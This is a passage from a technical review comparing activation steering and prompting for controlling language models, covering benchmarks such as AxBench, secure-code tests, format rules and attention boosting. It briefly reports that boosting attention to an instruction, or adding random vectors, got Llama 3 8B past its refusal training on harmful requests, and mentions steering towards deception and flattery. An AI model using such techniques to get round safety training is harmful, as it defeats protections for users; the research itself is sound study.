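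### Static analysers and other defences

Steering helped on both benchmarks. For the four models tested on both, the average gain in correct and secure programs was 5.3 points on CodeGuard+ and 2.4 on CWEval. The models started from a much lower level on CWEval, so the relative gains were similar. These results can't show how often a static analyser and a working attack would give the same result for the same program.

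Two other defences require more preparation. SafeCoder retrains the model on secure code. On CodeGuard+ it left Code Llama with only 25.5% correct and secure programs, about half as many as with steering, because most of its programs no longer worked. With Mistral the two methods were practically tied, at 49.0% for SafeCoder and 48.7% for steering. (The paper's table comparing the methods makes steering look worse there, apparently because it repeats the figures for unsteered Code Llama by mistake.)

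Constrained decoding forces the output to include or avoid certain pieces of code, following rules that people write in advance. On CodeGuard+, it scored higher than steering, with 59.2% against 52.9% for Llama 3.1 and 62.4% against 60.3% for DeepSeek-Coder. The team behind constrained decoding also created CodeGuard+, so the rules may suit its tasks unusually well. On CWEval, steering was about one point ahead for both models, which is close to the margin of error. Combining the two methods gave the best results on CodeGuard+ but added almost nothing on CWEval.

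The general vector also seems not to fix some weaknesses. In CodeGuard+ tasks about log injection, where an attacker can forge entries in a program's log, nearly all of steered Llama 3.1's answers passed the unit tests, but none passed the analysers' security checks. In another of Farinha's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 passed none of nine log-injection tests by default and all nine when given a list of security requirements. The models are too different to compare directly, but a separate vector for each weakness might work better than a general one. Wendlinger and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's activations differ between types of vulnerability, as separate vectors would require, but they didn't try using those differences for steering.

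## Benchmarks that set prompting against activation steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with a plain written request, which Rahman's and Wendlinger's experiments did not do. It tested hundreds of concepts, mostly in ordinary text, and prompting worked far better than steering. Steering methods have since improved and now beat simple prompts on some tasks. In one programming task, steering corrected many mistakes that examples in the prompt did little to fix.

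### How AxBench scores an answer

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into thousands of separate features. Language models had already written a short description of each feature, and Wu and colleagues drew 500 of these for each of four tests. The descriptions include everyday topics, such as "biographical information about a person", and technical ones, such as "layout attributes in a UI design context". Two of the tests use the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and the other two use the 9-billion-parameter version.

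The methods learn each concept from up to 144 sample answers. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them, including the concept in each, and Gemma wrote the other half without any special instruction.

The steered model then answers general requests that usually have nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o mini gives each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, for whether it stays on the topic of the request, and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

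score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

One concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and one request is to explain natural selection. With a prompt about the concept, Gemma 9B called natural selection fascinating and compared it to an artist carving a sculpture. The judge rated this answer 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so its score is

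3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

A weakly steered answer to the same request got 0 for the concept, because the judge found no trace of it, and 2 and 1 for the other ratings. Its ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean counts as 0 whenever any rating is 0. With ordinary averages, a method that changed nothing could get 0, 2 and 2 and still score 1.33 out of 2. Strong steering can instead produce gibberish. One such answer, full of music and happy people, got 1 for the concept and 0 for the other two ratings.

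For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, then scored the best strength on five others.

### Prompting in first place

For the prompting condition, a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. Wu and colleagues also tested finetuning, which means training the model further on the sample answers. These are the average scores, out of 2:

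| Method | How it works | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts text before the request | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small module that edits activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one steering direction per concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts one average activation from another | 0.24 | 0.24 |
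| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the feature's own direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Answers steered with an ordinary difference-in-means vector averaged 0.24. Since the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at least three quarters of those answers got a zero on at least one criterion.

Prompting scored about 50% higher with the larger model, while the simple vectors did not improve. A more capable model presumably understands an odd request better, whereas steering with a vector is equally crude in either model. However, two model sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

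The prompts also suited the test well, because the model that wrote them was told to make Gemma mention the concept even where it seemed out of context, which the judge scores highly. Few users want this, so AxBench measures how strongly a method can push a topic into an answer more than how useful the answer is.

A direction can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering a model to produce it. Wu and colleagues also used the difference-in-means vectors to detect concepts in text. Given one text with the concept and one without, the vectors ranked the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time, the best result of any method. Directions from a trained classifier were almost as good at detection but scored only 0.10 at steering.

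LoReFT, which matched prompting on the small model, also works by changing activations. Wu and colleagues count it as finetuning because it learns those changes through training. The result is therefore evidence mainly against steering with vectors computed by subtraction or taken from a sparse autoencoder, and less against changing activations in general.

The autoencoders may have scored poorly partly because their features were badly described. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to help select and label the features, and the autoencoders then scored close to LoRA on AxBench. LoRA scored well below prompting, so prompting still ranks first.

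### Removing other differences from the vector

The simple vectors may have done badly partly because of the sample answers. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so subtracting one average from the other also captures differences between the two models' writing. Similarly, if most of the samples for a concept are about cooking, the vector also captures cooking.

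Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to filter out such differences with a method called CCS. It needs samples for many concepts at once:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre.
2. Subtract the centre from the target concept's average.
3. Find the directions in which the target's activations spread out from the centre more than those of the other concepts do.
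4. Keep only the part of the difference that lies in those directions, and use it as the steering vector.

Suppose activations have two numbers, where the first reflects the concept and the second reflects whether the text is about cooking. If the target's samples happen to be mostly about cooking, the difference in step 2 might be (2, 3). The other concepts vary a lot in the second number but hardly at all in the first, so CCS keeps (2, 0). In formulas, step 3 takes the leading eigenvectors of

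A = S(target) − r × average of S(other concepts),

where S measures how far a concept's activations spread from the centre in each direction, and r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other concepts share.

Xenos and colleagues tested this on ten concepts by taking about 90% of the samples from a single group of topics. With steps 1 and 2 alone, the AxBench score fell from 0.565 with balanced samples to 0.306 with skewed ones. Full CCS still scored 0.543 with skewed samples, 88% of its balanced score.

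On 50 AxBench concepts, CCS scored 48 to 70% higher than the best of six other steering methods, depending on the model. Prompting remained ahead by about 0.2 points on all three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The results for Gemma include three other benchmarks, on truthful answers, personality traits and emotions:

| Benchmark | No steering | Prompting | Best other steering method | CCS |
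|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Truthfulness (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

CCS also beat prompting on the last three benchmarks with the other two models. But the prompt was only a short instruction, such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", and Gemma did worse on truthfulness with it than with no prompt. A better prompt might have closed some of these gaps.

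The team's tuning also favored steering. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the best score, but didn't check it on separate prompts as the original AxBench study did. Prompting had no such setting to tune. This may partly explain why Gemma 9B's difference-in-means score doubled from 0.24 in the original study to 0.48 here, while its prompting score hardly moved. The comparison among steering methods is fairer, since they all had this advantage. CCS has two extra settings, but even with both fixed it beat every other steering method on AxBench.

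People rated 296 of the answers and ranked the steering methods in the same order as the language model judge. They didn't rate any prompted answers, so their ratings support CCS's lead over other steering methods but can't be used to compare it with prompting.

Steering may have an advantage in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method on Qwen3 8B and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% in the first three turns to 71% in the last three. With CCS steering it fell from 93% to 80%, and with difference-in-means steering from 36% to 10%. The prompted replies dropped the concept while staying fluent, much as McMillan's coding agent gradually stopped writing a required comment. CCS kept replies on the concept, with some loss of fluency. With only 30 conversations per method,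 the final 9-point gap between CCS and prompting could be due to chance, and repeating the instruction every few turns might remove it.

### Format, length and forbidden words

In an older study, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used requests like "answer in lowercase letters only" and "wrap the output in JSON", a common data format. Because a script can check them, these constraints are closer than topics and emotions to the rules that developers write for coding agents. They tested four models, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

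They made each vector from pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without. For format rules, they also set the steering strength automatically, so that the activation's position along the vector matched its average when the prompt contains the instruction. Steering with the vector therefore reproduces part of the written instruction's effect inside the model.

| | Without steering | With steering |
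|---|---|---|
| No written format instruction | About 10% comply | About 30% comply |
| Written format instruction | 60–90% comply | Higher in two of four models |

By this report's measure of control, the vectors raised compliance by about 20 percentage points and the written instructions raised it by 50 to 80. The 10% in the first cell is the share of answers that complied by default, for instance because they happened to contain no commas.

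The bottom row is more useful to a user, who would normally write the instruction anyway. The gains came with a small loss in answer quality in most models, and a few steered answers contained nonsense or repeated themselves. Stolfo and colleagues steered only for rules where at least one layer had improved compliance in an earlier check, which protected the results from harmful vectors.

A steering vector averaged over many prompts can't capture some rules. One rule required the answer to end with a specific sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt, so the averaged vector could hardly contain the right sentence for any of them.

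Length suits steering better because the strength can be adjusted by degrees. Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for a film plot and steered it towards brevity. The plot had 324 words at strength 0, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. When the prompt also set a limit, from one to five sentences, steering made the model keep to each limit more often. However, the vector makes all answers shorter and doesn't specify a number of sentences, and adding "be brief" to the prompt might have had the same effect.

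Stolfo and colleagues first tried to ban words using vectors made from instructions such as "do not use the word *step*", but these vectors made the banned word more likely. The instruction has to mention the word, and the vector apparently captured the word better than the ban. They then succeeded by making a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A similar ban has worked in code. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders gave the best trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) and preserving its other abilities.

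Later work has focused on the damage caused by steering at a fixed strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) cites several studies in which emphasising an instruction made the text worse overall. Its method adjusts the steering strength at every step and checks that the output remains plausible.

### Type annotations in altered code

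In Python and TypeScript, programmers can label a variable with its type, such as `x: float` for a decimal number. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) had five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters fill in missing labels. They started with real programs for which a model gave the right type, then renamed variables and types or deleted other labels until it gave a wrong one. These changes don't affect what the program does, and they leave enough information to work out the right type. In one Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model answer `Repository`, a made-up type, instead of `dict`.

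The steering vector is the average activation for the original programs minus the average for the altered ones, measured just before the model writes the type. Lucchetti and Guha added it at five neighbouring layers and tested it on 100 other altered programs per model, all selected because the model got them wrong without steering. Steering at the best layers corrected 50 to 60% of the TypeScript answers when the programs mixed all the changes, and up to 80% when only types were renamed.

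Putting two examples of altered programs in the prompt almost always did worse than steering. Steering with random vectors also did much worse, so the gain doesn't come merely from disturbing the model enough to change its answer.

The result suggests the models had knowledge that the prompt didn't draw out. The same vector, averaged over hundreds of programs, has to help the model write `dict` in one new program and `float` in another, so the model must be getting the particular type from somewhere else. Vectors made from TypeScript also worked nearly as well on Python, which makes it unlikely that they just promote a few common type names. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that unfamiliar names fail to activate it.

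Most of the models had probably seen the original programs in training, so the vector may also work partly by helping them recognise a file and recall its labels. Testing programs written after the models' training would separate recall from working out the type. In either case, the model holds information that it doesn't use when it is given the altered code.

The case against prompting is weaker. The comparison tested only one kind of prompt, which gave two examples, and nobody tried an instruction such as "ignore the names and work out the type from how the code uses the variable". Steering also had the advantage of using the best layer out of many. The model had initially failed on every test program, so the results don't measure how many correct answers the vector would make wrong.

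Steering helped less when the wrong answer was vague. TypeScript accepts the type `any` for every value, so answering `any` causes no error but gives no information. The more often a model's original answers caused no error, the less steering improved its accuracy (a correlation of −0.69).

### Inputs on which steering fails or backfires

A steering vector can raise the average probability of the desired answer while lowering it on many inputs. For example, if a vector makes the desired answer 20 percentage points more likely on 70 inputs and 20 points less likely on another 30, the average is still a gain of 8 points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that real vectors can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

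Braun studied what makes steering reliable, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between paired training prompts pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it represents few of them well if they point in many directions. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of prompt were clearly separated along the vector. Researchers can check both conditions before using the vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced different vectors that worked about equally well, so better wording didn't fix unreliable steering.

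However, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.05) across 50 behaviours between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative samples. Braun's measure differs from theirs because it also takes into account how much the samples vary around their averages. The tasks differed as well, since Bas and Novak had Llama 3.1 8B write full answers.

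They tried strengths from 1 to 20. The intended behaviour became more pronounced at first, reached a peak at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell all the way. For one persona, a vegan, a vector made from more samples tolerated greater strength. The average scores for the intended behaviour, out of 100, varied a lot between categories:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
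|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but can't supply facts, such as details of Curie's life. That fits the missing closing sentences in the study by Stolfo and colleagues. But the exact ranking is doubtful, because in the experiment on strength, personas had some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the table.

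The scores in the table also leave out how much steering damaged the rest of the answer. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages may include steering strengths too high to be useful, but under AxBench's scoring, many answers with such low relevance or coherence would have lost most or all of their marks.

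Steering can also increase unwanted behaviour. The vector for hallucination (making things up) raised it by over 60 points more than a prompt did. Hallucination was the intended target here, but a vector made for another purpose could also increase it if the samples used to make that vector happened to differ in accuracy as well. Some of the measured increase may be incoherent text that the judge counted as hallucination.

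Format rules gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than the prompt.

### From topics to working code

Between 21 and 28% of the concepts in each AxBench test concern code, but the benchmark never runs the code that models write. An answer can get full marks for C++ syntax if it contains plausible C++ and stays on topic, even if the program wouldn't compile. Xenos and colleagues left code and mathematics out of their human ratings.

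Small faults matter more in code than in prose. A judge may still give a paragraph with one awkward phrase a 1 or 2 for fluency, but one wrong character can stop a program from running. The best steering strength for a topic may therefore be too high for code. When Wendlinger's team steered more strongly, its gain in correct and secure programs disappeared. Type prediction is a lenient test because the model writes only a few tokens under steering and has little chance to break anything else.

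The format experiments are probably the best guide to coding conventions, because a rule about quotation marks or naming is much like a rule about lowercase letters. For the lowercase rule, the written instruction had far more control than the vector. Steering might still help a small model that often fails to follow a coding convention. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the written rule with and without the vector, then running every program and checking its style.

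## What an instruction changes inside the model

Written instructions and steering vectors both work by changing a model's activations, so researchers can compare them directly. In small open models, an instruction has a strong effect at some points in an answer and almost none at others, while a standard steering vector changes the activations by the same amount and in the same direction at every token.

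### How later tokens use an instruction

Most current language models are transformers, in which information passes from one token to another through attention. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's activation. To process the current token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token so far, which gives a relevance score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the same softmax formula that it uses to choose the next token:

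weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far

Finally, it averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the current token's activation. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel. Attention is how the words "use tabs" at the top of the prompt can affect the first character a model writes on an indented line.

Attention weights add up to 1, so a longer context can shrink an instruction's share. Suppose an instruction has 10 tokens with a score of 2 each, and every other token has a score of 0. Each instruction token then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as a token outside the instruction. With 100 other tokens, the instruction gets 73.9 / (73.9 + 100) = 42% of the attention. With 1,000 it gets 7%, and with 10,000 it gets 0.7%, although its scores are the same.

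*LongGuard* (2026) measured this dilution in six models that check text for unsafe content. As the harmless text around an unsafe passage grew, the passage's share of attention fell. Repeating the passage removed the dilution, and its share was then higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not cause the fall.

Dilution may be one reason models drift from standing instructions. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models followed a system prompt less after a few rounds of dialogue. The researchers attributed this to fading attention. But other causes can produce the same drift. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a model keeps its first answer under 200 words as instructed but ignores the limit in the next two. The paper attributes this to earlier errors and distracting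 content as well as dilution.

Attention share is only a rough guide to influence. An average over heads can hide one head that attends almost entirely to the instruction. An attention weight also measures only how much of a value the model adds, so a large weight on an uninformative value changes little. Above all, the model can copy an instruction's content into later tokens and use it from there. That is how the best models in Christensen and colleagues' experiments could still write correct programs with the task description hidden. It may also be why a much longer configuration file didn't detectably reduce compliance in McMillan's experiment.

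### A prompt measured as an activation change

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure what a prompt does to the activations themselves. They first have a model answer a question with an extra instruction, such as one to flatter the user. Then they run the same answer through the model again without the instruction. At each token of the answer, they subtract the second activation from the first:

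effect of the instruction at a token = activation with the instruction − activation without it

The words of the answer are identical in both runs, so the difference comes from the instruction. This difference varied greatly between tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the instruction to flatter had its strongest effects at punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could have become more or less flattering. It changed almost nothing at many other tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation for other traits and models.

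The method measures what the instruction adds beyond the text written so far, so the instruction may have influenced a token even where the difference is small. By the middle of a flattering answer, the earlier sentences already indicate what kind of text should follow, and both runs contain those sentences.

The researchers also measured how much each layer contributes. Layers where the instruction changed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers where it had a wider effect. Earlier researchers had found the best layer for steering by trial. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, that layer was either the last one with a strong contribution from the prompt or the one right after it. Measuring a prompt's effect might therefore be a quicker way to choose which layer to steer.

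### Steering with the same pattern

The standard method adds αv at every token, so it could reproduce a prompt's effect only if that effect had the same direction and size everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but let the size vary. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes a strength from each token's own activation h:

h' = h + α × s(h) × v, where s(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

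The vectors v and w and the number b come from training. If w·h + b is −0.5 at one token, s is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If w·h + b is 2 at the next token, the model receives twice the vector v there. The overall strength α remains adjustable.

To train PSR, the researchers generate answers with the instruction and, for most of their tests, keep only those that follow it and make sense. They then adjust v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. An alternative version only makes the prompted answer more likely, without matching activations. Both versions require a prompt that works at least some of the time.

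In the first benchmark, the models had to be evil, flattering or prone to making things up. A language model judged how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so the table compares all methods at the coherence that prompting achieved:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
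| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token raised the score by 9 to 25 points when the researchers steered a single layer, but constant vectors did about as well when they steered every layer. So PSR's advantage over ordinary steering comes largely from training the vectors and steering more layers, and only partly from varying the strength by token.

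Some of that selection may happen in later layers. Just after a constant push in one layer, the activations were further from the prompted ones than without steering. In later layers they became closer than without steering, and their pattern across tokens began to resemble the prompt's. Applying PSR in all layers brought the activations closest to the prompted ones. For flattery in the smaller Llama model, the activations under PSR from the tenth layer on were closer to the prompted ones than the activations from two equivalent wordings of the instruction were to each other.

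The second benchmark uses the format rules from the study by Stolfo and colleagues. These are the percentages of answers that comply:

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo's vectors, rerun | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
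| Written instruction and PSR in one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

PSR alone roughly matched the written instruction on the three smaller models but did much worse on Gemma 9B. PSR did better than the instruction on three of the four models when rules whose details change from prompt to prompt, such as the number of sections, were left out.

Combining the written instruction with the version of PSR trained only on the answers raised compliance by 7 to 24 points but lowered coherence by up to 6 points out of 100. For several rules, the version that imitates activations hardly learned to match the prompt, so the effect of those instructions probably doesn't lie along one direction.

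On AxBench, where prompting had usually beaten steering, PSR in all layers scored 0.87 against 0.73 for prompting on Gemma 2B, and 1.12 against 1.08 on Gemma 9B. PSR scored higher because its answers contained more of the concept. On Gemma 2B, relevance to the question fell from 1.76 to 1.43 out of 2, so a user who wants the question answered might still prefer the prompt.

### Changing one token instead of adding one

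A prompt adds tokens, whereas steering changes existing ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing one token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding one.

The proof merges two tokens into one. Suppose the request's last token has a weight of 2 before the division and a value of 1, an added prompt token has a weight of 6 and a value of 5, and all the other tokens together have a weight of 8 and a value of 0. The head's output is (2 × 1 + 6 × 5) / 16 = 2. Without the added token, the output is the same if the last token's weight is changed to 8 and its value to 4, since 8 × 4 / 16 = 2.

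The attention weight and the value both depend on the token's activation, so a single change to the activation has to set both correctly. This is possible if some direction in the activations alters the attention score without altering the value. One part of the change can then set the value, and a second part, along that direction, can correct the weight.

The theorem covers one layer and assumes that everything else stays the same. In a real model, an added prompt token also changes the other tokens' activations, which later layers then use. If later tokens have sufficiently different queries, the same change no longer exactly matches the prompt token's effect. Zhu and Zhu prove that the resulting error grows at most in proportion to how far the query moves in the directions that matter. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.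 A typical instruction has dozens of tokens, so changing one token can at best approximate its effect.

The result still suggests that a steering vector may not need to be added throughout an answer. Zhu and Zhu tested this with Prefix Steering, which adds a vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few. They used ordinary difference-in-means vectors, which point only partly in the same direction as the changes constructed in the proof.

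Steering briefly may preserve the model's abilities because the later layers can process the rest of the answer without steering. Ordinary steering also changes the activations the model uses to work out a sum or recall a fact. With Prefix Steering, later tokens can still attend to the steered token, and the first words of the answer influence the rest. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a harmful request. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and refused without further steering.

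The researchers compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole answer on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three tasks called for safe, positive or polite answers, and for these the researchers measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two tasks were math problems whose final answer had to be either in a box, using the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, or in plain text. For these, they measured ability by whether the model solved the problem correctly. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 examples while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy.

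Steering one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and preserved more accuracy. Five tokens generally gave more control than one but somewhat lower accuracy, and full steering sometimes gave the most control. Zhu and Zhu show these results mainly in charts. The comparison may favour steering fewer tokens, because they computed the vectors from activations at the last prompt token, where one-token steering applies them. They also tried only four strengths for the ordinary vectors, each ten times the one before, so full steering might have done better at a strength in between.

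A single push has to be stronger to replace many weak ones. Zhu and Zhu estimate the strength from the attention that later tokens pay to each position:

strength at one token = strength at all steered tokens × (attention to all of them / attention to the one)

If all the steered tokens together get 40% of the attention and the last prompt token gets 5%, a strength of 0.1 on every steered token corresponds to roughly 0.8 on that last token alone. Among the strengths tested on OLMo 3 7B, the one from this formula best matched the attention output of full steering. But matching full steering too closely could also bring back the damage it causes, so the main experiments used strengths chosen by trial.

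The math tasks show that the effect can last, since the final answer comes after the model has reasoned through the problem. They also show that a prompt's success depends on the model's default format. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, which the models seem to prefer anyway, but steering controlled plain answers better than prompting did. However, the prompt for plain answers didn't forbid the box, and an explicit ban might have narrowed the gap.

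It is unclear why the effect lasts after steering stops. The changed activation may continue to influence later tokens, or the first few words written under steering may sustain the effect on their own. An experimenter could test this by keeping those words, recomputing their activations without steering, and letting the model continue. If the answer still complied, the words alone would be enough.

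### Raising attention to the instruction

When a model ignores an instruction, it may have failed to understand it or may have given it too little weight. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to investigate this. Its method, InstaBoost, keeps the instruction's wording and adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer. This multiplies each of those tokens' weights by M = e^B before softmax normalizes the weights to sum to 1.

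In the earlier example with 1,000 other tokens, M = 10 raises the instruction's share from 7% back to 42%. With 10,000 other tokens, the same M raises it only from 0.7% to 7%, so a fixed boost helps less in a very long context.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested 15 tasks on Llama 3 8B, choosing M between 1 and 20 on separate examples. The table shows the percentage of successful answers. For steering, it gives the best of five methods for each type of task:

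| Task type | No instruction | Instruction | Steering | Instruction with InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 52.7 | 88.0 |
| Seeking power or wealth | 16.0 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 92.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 5.0 | 64.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 |
| Answering factual questions | 59.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.6 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 59.4 |

The emotion results are the best evidence that the model had understood an instruction but given it too little weight. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction, without changing the wording, raised success from 50% to 92% for fear and from 60% to 94% for sadness. This doesn't prove that low attention caused the original failures, because the increase could also make up for some other weakness.

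Extra attention to the instruction didn't help with factual questions. The instruction there was simply to give the correct answer, and more weight on those words can't supply a fact the model lacks.

The results for harmful requests are harder to interpret. The model had been trained to refuse these requests, and the written instruction to answer anyway had no effect until InstaBoost strengthened it. But adding a random vector succeeded even more often, in 82.5% of cases, so disturbing the model may be enough to stop it refusing. The score also came from a classifier that detected harmful content and did not check whether the model had followed the instruction. The instruction required answers to start with "Sure,", but neither of the two boosted answers printed in the paper starts that way.

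Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the question. Another method, SpotLight, keeps the instruction's share of attention at or above a chosen minimum. When Guardieiro and colleagues set this minimum to 40% and asked a model to define art in a sad tone, it described its sadness and never mentioned art. InstaBoost kept answers more relevant, but the relevance score doesn't measure whether they are correct. When asked to name the world's longest river in a sad tone, the model named the Nile with the plain instruction. With InstaBoost, it lamented what the world had lost, and the printed answer breaks off without naming a river.

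*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports a similar experiment, in which boosting attention to the instruction also improved compliance. The boost made the models slightly worse at predicting text and led them to repeat the instruction in their answers. In conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant one with the same average.

### Position and strength

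With a written instruction, the model itself determines where the instruction matters, but the user can't set its strength. Writing "always" or "slightly" may change the effect, though nobody can say in advance by how much. A fixed vector has an exact strength setting but pushes at every token, whether or not there is anything to decide there. The newer methods combine these features in different ways:

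| Method | Where it acts | Adjustable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Varies by token, as the model computes it | No |
| Fixed vector | Every token | Yes |
| PSR | Varies by token, as learned from a prompt | Yes |
| Prefix Steering | The last prompt token and sometimes a few more | Yes |
| InstaBoost | Wherever the model attends to the instruction | Yes |

A rule like "use tabs" matters mainly at the start of an indented line. A fixed steering vector for tabs also affects the output while the model is writing a variable name or a formula, where it can only do harm. This could be one reason strong steering damages code, but none of these three studies measured this effect. They tested personality traits, emotions, safety, general concepts and the format of ordinary answers.

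The experiments also cover only open models. The token-by-token pattern comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, PSR's results from models with 2 to 9 billion, InstaBoost's from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and Prefix Steering's from models with up to 32 billion. Larger transformers also use attention, so a long context can dilute an instruction in them too. But they may follow plain instructions so reliably that a boost adds little, just as PSR helped the largest model least in the format tests.

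A coding experiment could begin with Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction, running the same program through a model with and without "use tabs" in the prompt to see whether the activations differ mainly at the starts of lines. If they do, adding a tabs vector only at those tokens should still make the model use tabs, and should break fewer programs than adding it everywhere.
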